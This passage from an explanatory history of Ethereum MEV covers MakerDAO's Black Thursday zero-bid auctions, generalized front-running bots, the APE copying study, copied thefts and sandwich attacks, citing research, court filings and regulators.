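The code set who could bid, by how much each bid had to improve on the last, and when bidding closed, but it set no minimum price and didn't require a second bidder. For the result to approach market value, at least two keepers who weren't cooperating had to be watching each lot, or a lone bidder had to believe that a rival might appear. The rival also needed enough DAI and the ability to get a bid into a block within ten minutes, and the contract didn't check whether any of these conditions held.

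These conditions were also likely to fail together. A crash in ether triggers more auctions, creates a rush for DAI and congests the network, all within hours. The 626 earlier auctions were therefore weak evidence of how the system would behave in a crash.

MakerDAO's designers had seen at least part of the problem. A December 2017 white paper, quoted in the borrowers' *Class Action Complaint* (2020), said the community would have to "incentivize a sufficiently large capital pool to act as Keepers", but no rule in the auction enforced this. According to the complaint, developers cut the auction window from three hours to one in June 2019, and to ten minutes that October. Shorter auctions expose keepers to less price risk but leave less time for delayed bids to arrive.

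### An exploit or a valid bid

In the bidders' defence, a low opening offer is normal in an open auction, and anyone could have beaten it. The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims* blames a shortage of keepers, which allowed one buyer to take about $6 million of ether for 1 DAI. The winners also had bots that could raise their fees when the network was busy, and any keeper could have built one.

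Glassnode calls the zero-price sales an exploit and points out that the auctions existed to raise enough DAI to repay the debts. That purpose is unusually well documented for a case of this kind, and the sales defeated it. But this doesn't show that the bidders owed the designers anything beyond a valid bid.

The bidders' conduct would look worse if they had caused the congestion. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* argues that somebody deliberately clogged the queue of pending transactions. This would have kept out rival bids, much as the winner of Fomo3D kept out rival buyers. In April 2020, MakerDAO said there was too little evidence to confirm or rule out an attack. Kjäer, who discussed Blocknative's analysis but did not re-examine the data, considered manipulation possible.

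The borrowers sued the Maker organizations, not the bidders. In their complaint, they called the sales "pseudo auctions" and said that Maker had promised a 13 percent penalty when borrowers actually stood to lose all their collateral. The lead plaintiff, Peter Johnson, lost 1,713.7 ETH, worth $208,000 at the time. They estimated that a working auction would have left him at least 348 ETH, or about $42,000, because most of the collateral would have gone towards his debt and the penalty. The headline figure of $8.3 million therefore overstates borrowers' losses from the zero bids.

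MKR holders first voted to compensate borrowers, but in September 2020 they decided to pay nothing. CoinDesk reported that only 38 votes came in and that 65 percent of the vote favoured zero compensation. It also reported that the voters had a stake in the result, because compensation would have diluted their tokens.

In February 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed all the claims, according to Skadden's *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023), a note from the law firm that defended two of the organizations. Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash* reports that the judge allowed Johnson to amend the complaint, and he refiled against one company. That company settled for $1.16 million without admitting wrongdoing, which left open whether the zero bids were legitimate. The court approved the settlement on February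 9, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024).

### The redesigned auction

MKR holders changed the settings within days, extending the ten-minute window to six hours and raising the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ETH. In August 2020 a new version of the contracts also capped the debt under auction at any one time. The old auction design kept working when the price of ether fell about 30 percent that September, but this was a much easier test. Kjäer estimates that liquidations affected 0.76 million DAI of debt during the September drop, against 18.14 million on March 12 and 13. A drawback of the six-hour window was that it tied up keepers' DAI for longer.

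In spring 2021 MakerDAO began replacing the system with a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. *StableSims* (2022), a simulation study of the new incentives, explains that the contract takes its starting price from the price feed and that a purchase settles at once. A keeper no longer needs its own DAI. In a single transaction, it can borrow DAI through a flash loan, buy the ether, sell it on an exchange and repay the loan. If any step fails, Ethereum cancels them all. When an auction has run too long or its price has dropped too far, purchases stop until a keeper restarts it.

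The restart rule replaces part of the old assumption with a check in the code. A lone keeper can still wait for a lower price, but only down to the limit, so it cannot get the collateral for nothing. The design still depends on a reasonably accurate price feed, exchanges with enough DAI to buy the ether, and keepers' ability to get transactions into a block.

There is little evidence from later crashes. In August 2021 Kjäer reported that almost all auctions under the new system had covered their debts, but warned that the system might not be proven until another shock on the scale of March 2020. bitbank's *ETHの下落でMakerDAOの大型ポジションが清算される*, an undated Japanese news item, reports that a single position of 67,500 ETH, worth about $105 million, was fully liquidated as ether fell to $1,650. That is more than twelve times the value of the ether taken in March 2020, but bitbank does not give the collateral's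 sale prices.

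## Bots that copy transactions they do not understand

The arbitrage bots of the fee wars and the keepers in MakerDAO's auctions each did one job, and somebody had worked out beforehand why that job was profitable. A generalized front-runner copies any pending transaction that would make it money, whatever the transaction does, and nobody has to work out why beforehand.

Such a bot watches the mempool and copies each transaction that arrives, replacing the sender's address with its own. It first runs the copy on its own computer, against the current state of the ledger. If this trial run ends with a gain larger than the fee, the bot sends the copy to the network with a slightly higher fee than the original sender's, so that the copy runs first. Otherwise, it drops the copy.

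*Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* gives the example of a contract that pays a prize for the answer to a puzzle. Suppose somebody spends a week finding the answer and submits it. A bot copies the transaction, and the copy runs first and collects the prize, so the solver earns nothing. Nothing in the bot's program represents the puzzle or the fact that there was one. The contract's author meant to reward whoever solved the puzzle, but the code pays the first account that sends the right answer.

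The bot's owner never has to study the contracts involved, because the bot uses the trial run to choose which transactions to copy. This test is simple enough to fool, and people have since laid bait that passes the trial run and then costs the bot money.

### The rescue attempt of August 2020

In August 2020, someone asked in Uniswap's support channel about liquidity tokens mistakenly sent to a pool's own contract. These tokens are receipts for a depositor's share of the pool. Dan Robinson of the investment firm Paradigm first assumed the misdirected tokens were lost for good, but late that night he realized that anyone could take them. When a depositor withdraws, the contract checks how many liquidity tokens it holds and pays out their value to whatever address the caller gives. The misdirected tokens were worth about $12,000 and had been there for about eight hours.

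*Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Paradigm's account of what followed, takes its title from a science-fiction novel in which anyone who reveals their position is destroyed. Philip Daian, who co-wrote "Flash Boys 2.0", had once told Robinson about generalized front-runners. If they existed, the obvious rescue transaction would show them where the money was.

Robinson, his colleague Georgios Konstantopoulos, and several engineers therefore split the rescue into two transactions. The first would switch on a contract they had written, and the second would use that contract to fetch the money. A bot that tried out only the second would see it fail. Both had to land in the same block, so that bots would have little time to discover that the two belonged together.

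Infura, a service that passes users' transactions to the network, kept rejecting the second transaction because it looked certain to fail, as the team had intended. After several failed attempts, the team was under time pressure and let the second transaction go into a later block than the first. By then the contract was switched on, so anyone who tested the second transaction would have seen it work. Someone else took the money within seconds of the transaction reaching the mempool.

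The team had also allowed only its own account to use its contract. This didn't help, because the contract called Uniswap's contract, and anyone could make that call directly. A bot that examines each step of a trial run can copy the profitable step and leave out the rest.

The post doesn't identify who took the money, and the case that it was a bot rests on the timing. Nobody touched the money for eight hours, and then it was taken within seconds of the rescue attempt. The timing also suggests that the bots of 2020 were reading other people's transactions rather than searching contracts for unclaimed money, or at least that their searches had missed this money. They needed a person (or, more recently, an AI agent) to make the discovery first.

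A second group managed a similar rescue a few months later, according to "Frontrunner Jones". It sent its transactions directly to SparkPool, a mining pool, which put them into a block without showing them to the rest of the network. The bots had nothing to copy, but the rescuers had to trust SparkPool not to take the money itself.

### Bait, and a count of the copies

Alex Manuskin, a researcher at the wallet company ZenGo, set out to catch these bots and describes the experiments in *Scientists in Action* (Manuskin, 2020). As bait, Manuskin used money in a contract that would pay anyone who called it, then tried to withdraw the money and watched for someone else to withdraw it first.

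According to CoinDesk's *New Research Sheds Light on the Front-Running Bots in Ethereum’s Dark Forest*, bots copied a withdrawal only if the amount was large enough to be worthwhile. The first withdrawal to attract a bot waited about three minutes to enter a block. The bot offered 0.000001111 gwei more, and its copy went ahead of the original in the same block. The bot seemed to have been running since May 2018 and had made only about $10,000.

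Manuskin ran a second test with slightly more money and hid the withdrawal behind another contract. A different bot found it anyway, and both transactions were in a block within seconds. The account that collected this bot's money held 300 ETH, then worth $180,000. The bot also did arbitrage, so how much of that came from copying is unknown.

Manuskin concluded that generalized front-runners were more common than people might think, and that any call paying whoever sent it was very likely to attract one. Two catches are too few to show how common these bots were, but they confirm that Paradigm's loss was not an isolated case and that one layer of concealment was not enough.

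In "Frontrunner Jones", Christof Ferreira Torres, Ramiro Camino and Radu State tried to count three classes of front-running in Ethereum's first 11.3 million blocks, up to November 2020. In displacement, the attacker's transaction takes the place of the victim's, and the attacker doesn't care whether the victim's then fails. Insertion is the sandwich attack, which needs the victim's trade to go through. Suppression is the block-filling used to win Fomo3D.

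| Class | Attacks found | Average profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 2,983 | $1,538 | about $4.6 million |
| Insertion | 196,691 | $65 | about $12.8 million |
| Suppression | 51 | about $20,000 | about $1.0 million |
| All | 199,725 | $92 | $18.41 million |

The first two totals are the number of attacks multiplied by the average profit. The suppression row is the overall figures minus the other rows.

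Copying is a type of displacement. To find it, the researchers looked for pairs of transactions in which the victim's input data appeared almost whole inside the data of an earlier, better-paying transaction. The two had to come from different senders and go to different contracts. They then re-ran each pair in both orders and kept it only if the order changed what the transactions did. They checked random samples by hand and found no false positives.

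The researchers missed some copies. A bot can send its copy straight to the contract that pays out, without using a contract of its own, and the ledger then shows two unrelated accounts calling the same function. An honest user who happened to be quicker would leave the same record, so the researchers excluded these cases and called their results lower bounds.

Copying looks concentrated. One operator, with 16 accounts and three contracts, carried out 2,249 of the 2,983 attacks and earned about $4.15 million, roughly 90 percent of the profit. The operator's bot may not have been a generalized front-runner, since a bot built to copy one kind of transaction leaves the same traces as one that copies everything.

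At least three quarters of the copies outbid their victims by less than a hundredth of a gwei. Unlike the bots in the fee wars, the sender of a copied transaction usually doesn't know there is an auction, so doesn't raise their own bid in response.

### How much a perfect copier could earn

Traders learned to protect themselves by writing contracts that only their own accounts could use. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) tested how much protection this gave. The researchers built a program called APE, which first tries simply replacing addresses. If the trial run fails, APE finds the check that stopped it and prepares its own version of the contract with that check disabled. The researchers ran APE on past transactions from August 2021 to July 2022 on Ethereum and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a rival network that runs the same kind of contract. They did not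 send any of the copies.

| | Ethereum | BSC |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions tested | 431 million | 2.37 billion |
| Copyable by plain substitution | 43,979 | 516,128 |
| Simulated profit from these | $13.87 million | $13.25 million |
| Copyable only with altered contracts | 26,127 | 52,799 |
| Simulated profit from these | $135.08 million | $29.45 million |
| Total simulated profit | $148.96 million | $42.70 million |

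Only about one Ethereum transaction in 6,000 was worth copying. The traders' checks would have stopped a simple bot from taking about nine tenths of the money, but they would not have stopped APE. APE needed an average of 0.07 seconds to prepare a copy, and Ethereum's blocks were then about 13 seconds apart.

The totals are an upper limit on what a copier could have earned. They assume a miner who sees every transaction, including those sent privately, can always go first, and has no rival with the same program. If two such copiers competed, most of the profit would probably go to fees. Qin and colleagues also ran APE live on Ethereum for 26 days, again without sending any transactions, and it detected 4,045 opportunities. Nearly all the copies were ready before the next block arrived, but the researchers measured only the program's speed and did not estimate profit.

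Of the hundred most profitable cases on Ethereum that required altered contracts, 55 were arbitrage or liquidation, but these would have earned a copier only $8.66 million. Another 29 were transactions from 13 known attacks on contracts and would have earned $73.74 million, about half of the total simulated profit on Ethereum. Most of these were thefts, but 12 of the 29 transactions came from people who said they were rescuing the money. A copier would have taken the money from the rescuers as readily as from the thieves. The rescuers had sent ten of their 12 transactions to miners privately, which Qin and colleagues suggest was partly a precaution against being copied.

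A further $28.58 million had passed through a single contract that let any caller choose where its deposits went. The money always reached its intended destination, but a copier could have redirected it. The researchers classed this as a previously unreported vulnerability. APE did not need to identify the flaw to copy the transactions, and the researchers found it only because they looked into why the copies were so profitable.

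APE can't invent an attack without someone else's transaction to use as a template. It also fails when adapting the template requires understanding the purpose of a contract's rule. Qin and colleagues give the example of a contract that releases its money to anyone who includes a valid signature made with their own key. A person who read that rule would sign with their own key. APE can't create a new signature, and the one in the original transaction was made with someone else's key.

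APE also cannot copy a strategy that is spread over several transactions. Qin and colleagues therefore suggest splitting transactions as a defence, which is close to what Robinson's team tried in 2020, but the parts then no longer succeed or fail together. A strategy that uses a flash loan cannot be split at all, because the borrower has to repay the loan within the same transaction. Thieves often rely on flash loans for the large sums their attacks require. *Surviving in Dark Forest*, a later study of both networks, introduces a tool for detecting the evasive designs that contract developers use against front-running bots.

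### Copying a theft

When a thief's transaction would empty a contract all at once, a bot that copies it can get the money instead of the thief. In September 2026, a bot called Yoink took $7.7 million from an attacker this way. Some flaws only let people take money in portions, so others can copy the first theft after it is on the ledger. These copiers don't need to watch the mempool and may not need a bot.

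The Nomad bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, had a flaw of the second kind. In August 2022 a faulty update left it accepting withdrawals that nobody had validated. After the first thefts, hundreds of accounts joined in, and the bridge lost about $190 million. People could copy an earlier withdrawal that had worked, put their own address in it and send it again, doing by hand what generalized front-runners do automatically. Some of these people later returned the money.

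On November 18, 2026, attackers drained sBOLD, a savings product run by the asset manager K3 Capital, in an attack that involved a repeatable flaw and a bidding war. Molly White, in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*, attributes the attack to an error in how the vault priced its holdings. According to the news site Radar Digital's summary of K3's post-mortem, the cause was how the vault managed permissions when converting tokens. A series of copycats followed the first theft, and the money was gone within minutes. K3 paused the vault 40 minutes after the attack began.

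Radar Digital's *Ethereum* reports an analysis by the data firm Bitquery, which linked the incident to 97 transactions that removed $3.42 million in about eight minutes. A single copying bot withdrew $1.91 million, or 56 percent. The wallet behind the original exploit and another wallet it had funded received about $520,000 together, less than a third of what that bot withdrew.

The copiers did not keep everything they took either, because they were bidding against one another for places in the same few blocks. The price of priority in one block reached 44 ETH. Block builders received about $1.78 million, just over half of everything taken from the vault. According to K3, the builders passed on practically all of it to the recipients of validators' fees. Radar Digital notes that there is no evidence the builders knowingly took part.

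Bots competing for an ordinary arbitrage also give up most of their revenue, but here the revenue was depositors' savings. Copying cut the original attacker's share, but it probably also emptied the vault sooner and left K3 less time to react. It is impossible to say whether the first attacker would have taken everything alone.

### Returned funds and who decides

Some operators have returned money their bots captured. On July 30, 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in Vyper, a programming language for contracts, and took about $52 million from several projects, including the exchange Curve. A trading bot whose operator used the name c0ffeebabe.eth got ahead of one of the attacks and captured $5.4 million. Fortune (2023) reports that the operator returned the money after Curve's team got in touch, but says the interception may have been luck. The bot was built for arbitrage and would presumably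 have made the same trade whoever the money belonged to.

The protocol Makina lost 1,299 ETH (about $4.1 million) in January 2026. The attacker sent the transaction through the public mempool, where an MEV operator front-ran it, so the attacker's own transaction failed. CryptoSlate's *Explosive truth behind crypto bots that front-run thieves to “save” funds*, written while the operator still held the money, criticizes the lack of an agreed reward, a deadline or any way to make the operator pay. The operator could have demanded a ransom or kept everything.

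Two days after the theft, Makina announced that it had 920 ETH back. AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026) reports that the operator had received 1,023 ETH and kept a tenth as a reward. The security firm QuillAudits (2026) traced the other 276 ETH to a validator, and this was probably a payment for putting the operator's transaction first. So even with a cooperative operator, Makina had recovered about 71 percent at that point, and the largest missing part was held by the validator, who had not chosen to intervene.

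The reward followed the terms of Safe Harbor, a scheme by the security group SEAL. Protocols that join give outsiders advance permission to intervene during an attack. The outsiders must send the money to a stated address within 72 hours and may keep a reward fixed beforehand. SEAL says the Nomad theft prompted the scheme, because people willing to help at the time feared prosecution for breaking into the bridge themselves. By early 2026, SEAL said the scheme covered more than $16 billion at Uniswap and other large protocols.

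Safe Harbor gives operators a legal way to be paid for returning money. That may persuade an operator with a reputation to protect, but it can't compel an anonymous one. K3 had to ask for its money back after the event, and offered 15 percent of whatever was returned. The copiers had already paid out much of their takings in fees, so 15 percent might not have covered their costs.

Whether these bots protect anyone therefore depends mostly on whether their owners return the money. If an owner keeps it, the victim of the copied theft has still lost the same amount. Public cases probably make returns look more common than they are, because protocols announce recoveries, while owners who keep the money have no reason to draw attention to it.

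Qin and colleagues suggest that validators could deliberately use a program like APE for protection, copying attacks as they arrive and refunding the victims, perhaps in exchange for a bounty. They leave the incentives for later work, although these are the difficult part, because a validator who can take a thief's money can also keep it. The program would also need a way to recognize attacks. APE checks only whether copying a transaction makes money, which can be true of arbitrage as well as theft. A validator would have to understand transactions well enough to decide which to seize and whom to refund, whereas APE can copy them without that understanding.

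This kind of rescue also requires the theft to be visible before it runs. Makina's attacker used the public mempool, where anyone can see pending transactions, but CryptoSlate reports that attackers increasingly use private channels visible only to some builders.

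## Sandwich attacks and the price limit a trader sets

A bot gains nothing by copying most ordinary trades. If it copies somebody's purchase of ether, it just buys ether at the market price. To profit from such an order, the bot has to leave it in place and sandwich it between two trades of its own. This takes advantage of the limit the trader sets, which is the worst price they will accept.

### One purchase, from the trader's side

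Suppose a DEX pool charges no fee and holds 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. The price is 3,000 USDC per ETH, and the product of the two reserves is 3 billion. A trader wants to spend 30,000 USDC on ETH. The payment will raise the pool's USDC to 3,030,000, so the pool must keep 3,000,000,000 / 3,030,000, or about 990.10 ETH. The trader can expect the rest, about 9.90 ETH.

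The trader may not get exactly this amount, because somebody else may trade in the pool first. Exchanges therefore let traders set a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall they will accept. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the order sets a minimum of about 9.80 ETH, and the contract cancels the trade if it would deliver less.

A bot reads the order in the mempool, including the minimum. It buys ETH from the pool first, which raises the price. The trader's order runs next, at the higher price, and raises it further. The bot then sells its ETH back to the pool for more than it paid. If the bot has pushed the price as far as the limit allows, the trader gets 9.80 ETH instead of 9.90, a difference worth roughly $300.

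The pool's reserves show how much the bot gained. The bot returned all the ETH it bought, so the pool has lost only the 9.802 ETH that went to the trader and now holds 990.198 ETH. At that level, the pricing rule requires a reserve of 3,029,697 USDC. The trader's payment alone would have brought the reserve to 3,030,000 USDC, and the bot has the missing 303 USDC.

A sandwiched order looks normal to the trader because it succeeds and returns an amount within the range the trader approved. A trader who notices the shortfall has to look up the neighbouring transactions to find out whether a bot caused it or another buyer happened to trade first.

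### A safeguard that works as a target

The trader expects to receive close to 9.90 ETH and sets the minimum as protection in case the price moves. The contract checks only that the amount received is at least the minimum, and it has no information about why the price moved.

The trader's minimum determines how much a profit-maximizing bot can take, because any ETH the trader receives above it could have gone to the bot. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), a study of sandwich attacks across blockchains, points out that if the bot pushes the price past the trader's limit, the order reverts and the attack fails. The bot therefore has a reason to bring the price close to the limit without crossing it.

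MakerDAO's auctions had no minimum price, and some of the collateral sold for nothing. An exchange order has a minimum, which caps the trader's loss but also lets a bot see how bad a price the trader can be made to take. That one number has to cover both how much ordinary market movement the trader can tolerate and how much they are willing to lose to somebody who moves the market on purpose. Most people would give a much lower figure for the second.

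Online auctions have a similar weakness. A bidder on eBay enters a maximum, and the site raises the bid only as far as needed to beat rival bids. A dishonest seller can use a second account to push the price up towards that maximum. eBay bans this and keeps the maximum secret, whereas anyone can see a trader's limit in Ethereum's mempool.

### Where the victim's money goes

In *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, Rutgers University economists Mizrach and Yoshida (2025) describe an attack from May 10, 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ETH on an obscure token called RATO and received 157.4 million tokens. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that the trader would have received 167.1 million without the attack, a shortfall of 5.8 percent, or about $115.

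The real loss was probably larger. The estimate matches what the trader would have received at the bot's average price, but the trader's order was only about half as large as the bot's, so without the bot it would have moved the price less.

The bot took in $128 and kept $4.32. It spent almost all of the rest on the fee for its second transaction, which Mizrach and Yoshida count as the builder's share. As with arbitrage, competition between bots uses up most of the gain.

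The split was the same on a larger scale in October 2024. The MEV data firm EigenPhi recorded 124,946 sandwich attacks that month and estimated the bots' net profit at $337,279, or $2.70 per attack. Mizrach and Yoshida put the fees on the closing transactions at $7.89 million, more than twenty times as much. These fees funded nearly a tenth of what builders paid validators for the right to fill their blocks. Validators therefore earn money from sandwich attacks without running bots, and they earn more as bots compete harder.

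### The rise of jaredfromsubway.eth

The best-known sandwich bot is run by an operator called jaredfromsubway.eth. According to *EigenPhi*, CoinMarketCap's summary of a report by the data firm of that name, the bot started on February 27, 2023 and made little money until mid-April, when traders rushed into small, speculative tokens. Many of these were memecoins, which are tokens based on internet jokes. ESMA notes that attackers favour memecoin traders because prices are volatile and buyers typically set a high slippage tolerance.

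The Block's *A trading bot is making sandwiches amid memecoin craze* (2023) reported that the operator spent over $1.1 million on fees in 24 hours that April, while the bot earned about $700,000. According to a count quoted by Unchained (2023), the bot used 7 percent of all gas on Ethereum over a day. By May, its transactions appeared in more than 60 percent of blocks. The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months* (2023) reported a total of 238,000 attacks on more than 106,000 victims.

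The operator won partly by paying validators more. A rival known as Yannick said they had been giving validators 97 percent of their proceeds for months, until jaredfromsubway.eth offered 99.9 percent. Yannick added that jaredfromsubway.eth's bot sandwiched several tokens in a single transaction and finished with an arbitrage, so it had more revenue to bid with. Heimbach and colleagues later found that sandwiches covering two pools at once were common on Ethereum until late 2024, and suggested that bots combined them to save gas.

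Reports of the bot's earnings differ by a factor of almost ten, apparently because of a misreading. The Block reported proceeds of $34 million, from revenue of $40 million minus $6 million in fees. CoinMarketCap's summary gives revenue of $40.6 million and a profit of $6.3 million, so the $34 million looks like the amount the bot spent. Yannick estimated a lower profit, between $3.5 million and $4.5 million. Both profit figures are below the roughly $7.5 million that somebody stole by tricking the bot in June 2026, as reported by Torpey (2026) in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*.

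Sandwich attacks remained concentrated. In three years of data to June 2026, Heimbach and colleagues found that one bot carried out 55 percent of the attacks on publicly visible orders.

### Counting the attacks

*Frontrunner Jones* found fewer than 200,000 sandwich attacks up to November 2020. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (Chi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found 3,016,971 up to August 2023. Chi, Hu and colleagues looked for two transactions, by the same account or through the same contract, that traded in opposite directions before and after a victim's order and made the attacker a profit. About 13 percent of the attacks enclosed more than one victim. In another 1 percent, the bot linked three or more of its own transactions around several victims, and the median profit from these attacks was almost five times that of an ordinary sandwich.

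Later counts are harder to reconcile. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) covers the last two months of 2024, while Heimbach and colleagues covered July 2023 to June 2026. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on Flashbots' forum, cites EigenPhi's figures for total and average profit over a 30-day period around March 2026, which together imply a more recent count of about 62,000 attacks.

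| Source | Period | Attacks per day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenPhi, in Mizrach and Yoshida | October 2022 to September 2024 | more than 4,400 | whatever EigenPhi's software detects |
| EigenPhi, in Mizrach and Yoshida | October 2024 | 4,031 | the same |
| Mancino and Rezzoli | November and December 2024 | 1,928 | attacks on public orders, with one account sending both bot transactions |
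| Heimbach and colleagues | July 2023 to June 2026 | 1,630 | attacks on public orders by 195 persistent sandwich bots |
| EigenPhi, in *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* | 30 days around March 2026 | about 2,100 | whatever EigenPhi's software detects |

Ethereum adds about 7,200 blocks a day, so the first row works out to roughly six attacks per ten blocks. Mizrach and Yoshida describe this as more than one every two blocks. By EigenPhi's count, the rate fell by about half between October 2024 and March 2026.

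Differences in how studies identify sandwich attacks explain little of the variation. Chi and colleagues compared their results with ZeroMEV, the public dataset that Mancino and Rezzoli later used, over the same blocks. The totals were about 1 percent apart, at 1.27 million and 1.25 million. Each method found tens of thousands of attacks that the other missed, but in nearly equal numbers.

Filters make a much larger difference. Heimbach and colleagues wanted to exclude ordinary high-frequency traders, whose purchases and sales sometimes land on either side of another trader's order by chance. They kept a bot only if it had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60 percent of them were profitable, and sandwiching accounted for at least a quarter of its trades. This gave 1.79 million attacks. Raising the last threshold to a third would have cut the total to 0.76 million, mostly by excluding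 the busiest bot, which had made 985,291 attacks. Sandwiching made up 29 percent of that bot's trades.

At least part of the decline after 2024 is real, because it appears within single datasets. ZeroMEV labelled 86,906 publicly visible victims in November 2024 and 50,980 in December. Heimbach and colleagues, using one method throughout, also found a sharp drop in daily attacks from late 2024.

### Estimating the losses

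Published dollar figures may refer to a bot's revenue, its profit after fees, or its victims' losses. Fees take most of the revenue, so a bot's profit can be small even when its victims lose a lot. ESMA, using EigenPhi's data, puts sandwich bots' average revenue at $16.8 million a month from December 2022 to January 2025. Mizrach and Yoshida quote EigenPhi's estimate of net profit, $81.1 million over the 23 months to October 2024, or about $3.5 million a month. The profit for October 2024 was about a tenth of that monthly average.

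Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that victims lost $11.34 million in October 2024. They took other researchers' estimate of 4,500 ETH in monthly losses between May 2020 and September 2022 and multiplied it by the later price of ether. Attacks could have become much larger or smaller in the meantime. As a rough check, the bots' fees and net profits for the month add up to $8.2 million. Most of this must have come from victims, though some bots also earned money from arbitrage in the same transactions, so the $11.34 million estimate is at least plausible.

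The $7.2 million a month in the same paper's abstract is an estimate of the extra fees all Ethereum users together would have to pay to secure a place in the first quarter of each block. It is easily mistaken for sandwich losses.

Errors in pricing obscure tokens can greatly inflate estimates of sandwich profits and losses. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a trade in which somebody spent $1.44 on a token and EigenPhi's dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. The token's contract took a 90 percent fee on every trade, and the dashboard credited the bot with tokens it never received. Three such cases made up 99 percent of the $4.75 million in profit displayed for the 30 days. Repricing them lowered the bots' average profit from about $76 per attack to under $1, and the average cost to a victim from about $98 to $22. At the same rate of attacks, victims would lose about $17 million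 a year rather than roughly $75 million. Flashbots runs part of the market these bots use, so it has an interest in low figures, but the post traces each error through transactions that anyone can look up.

Typical attacks are small. The median public sandwich in Heimbach and colleagues' data brought in around $10 before gas. Mancino and Rezzoli calculated losses for a smaller group of 3,126 privately sent orders that bots had still sandwiched. The median loss was $27, but the mean was $137 and the largest was $2,745. A few badly protected orders account for much of the total, so the mean overstates the typical loss.

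### Leaving less for the bot to take

A tighter limit reduces what a bot can gain. In the example, lowering the tolerance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would cut a bot's maximum gain from about $300 to about $30, before gas and, in a real pool, trading fees. But an ordinary purchase just ahead of the trader's could then make the order fail, and the trader would still owe gas. Software can adjust the limit to each trade, and Mancino and Rezzoli cite theoretical work in which this greatly reduces losses.

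Another approach is to hide the limit. MEVBlocker, a service that shows users' trades to searchers so they can bid for harmless arbitrage, removes the slippage tolerance before sharing the trades. Searchers learn that a trade is coming but not the worst price the trader would accept.

Private submission to builders hides the whole order. The share of Ethereum's exchange trades that were publicly visible before execution fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to below 20 percent in mid-2026, according to Heimbach and colleagues. This probably explains much of the decline in public attacks, but some of the activity may have moved to other networks. ESMA reported in 2025 that sandwich trading was growing on BNB Chain, a network popular for memecoins, while receding slightly on Ethereum.

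Some traders appear to have learned from being attacked. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, 13,473 of 36,205 victims, or 37 percent, began sending orders privately within 60 days of their first public sandwich. After a seventh attack the share was 54 percent. The size of the loss made almost no difference to who switched. These figures probably overstate the effect of the attacks, because private submission was already spreading, from 32 percent of all transactions in November 2024 to 50 percent in February 2025, and the study does not compare victims with similar traders who had not been attacked.

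Evidence from other chains also suggests that hiding orders works. Rollups are faster, cheaper chains that post their results to Ethereum, and most have no public mempool. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) searched several rollups for trades arranged like sandwiches and found that the median one lost money. Most were therefore probably coincidences.

Batch auctions remove the advantage of going first. An exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval and gives them the same price. If a bot's purchase, the trader's purchase and the bot's sale all fall into one batch, the bot buys and sells at the same price, so it gains nothing. ESMA lists batch auctions among the ways to make ordering fairer, but warns that such methods can add delay and may give more control to whoever runs them.

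### Theft, a fee or market abuse

Blockworks' *Sandwich Attacks* says in the bots' defense that they arguably steal nothing and only extract the most value they can under the conditions they find. The trader signed an order that set a minimum amount to receive, and the contract delivered at least that much. Nobody broke into an account or misled the exchange's code. On this view, a trader who accepts 10 percent fewer tokens than quoted has offered to pay about 11 percent more for each one.

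That overstates what the trader consented to. A trader who accepts a worse price if the market moves hasn't agreed to let somebody move the market in order to charge that price. The argument also depends on traders knowing what the setting exposes them to. ESMA thinks many don't understand the risk and may not know that a public mempool exists.

Victims' behaviour fits either side's account. Mancino and Rezzoli found that many traded again on the day of the attack, and that only about 7.5 percent stayed away for 60 days after their first attack. According to Mancino and Rezzoli, those who carried on may have regarded the loss as a cost of trading or may not have noticed it.

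According to a research project description from the University of Illinois (2025), a sandwich attack behaves economically like a hidden fee that varies with the token, the state of the market, and how the trader places the order. The comparison describes the cost well, but it doesn't settle whether charging it is legitimate. An exchange publishes its fee and provides a trade in return, whereas the trader in the example would have had the same trade at a better price without the bot.

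Those who call sandwich attacks market abuse can point to conventional exchanges. Mizrach and Yoshida note that in 2004 the New York Stock Exchange's main market-making firms paid more than $240 million in fines for trading ahead of their customers' orders. But those firms were handling the orders they traded against, and the operators of sandwich bots usually are not.

ESMA rejects the argument that front-running is a meaningless concept on blockchains, where pending transactions are public. Some parties see orders earlier or in more detail than others, including the operators of the nodes and applications through which users submit them. Whoever proposes a block also has a temporary monopoly over the sequence of its transactions. Early information applies much more to insiders than to a bot that watches the public mempool, but control over sequence also matters for the bot, because a sandwich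 works only if somebody with that control sells it the places before and after the victim's trade.

The legal status of sandwich attacks is unsettled. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation does not mention MEV and does not directly cover decentralized exchanges. It does require the firms it regulates to report suspicious orders, and ESMA says that under proposed technical standards this may include instances of MEV. ESMA does not call sandwich attacks unlawful, and mainly urges developers to find remedies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2024 that industry and academics were divided over whether MEV is market manipulation. In the United States, prosecutors accused two brothers in May 2024 of taking $25 million from sandwich traders, in the first criminal case of its kind. Prosecutors did not charge the traders, and ESMA worried that the case might make sandwiching look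 respectable.

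## The move to private channels after 2021

Until 2021, sandwich bots competed for places in a block by bidding in public, as arbitrage bots had in 2018. Within about a year, private channels to miners had almost entirely replaced public bidding. Researchers had data from both periods, which makes the change the clearest before-and-after comparison in the history of MEV.

### Sealed bids for miners

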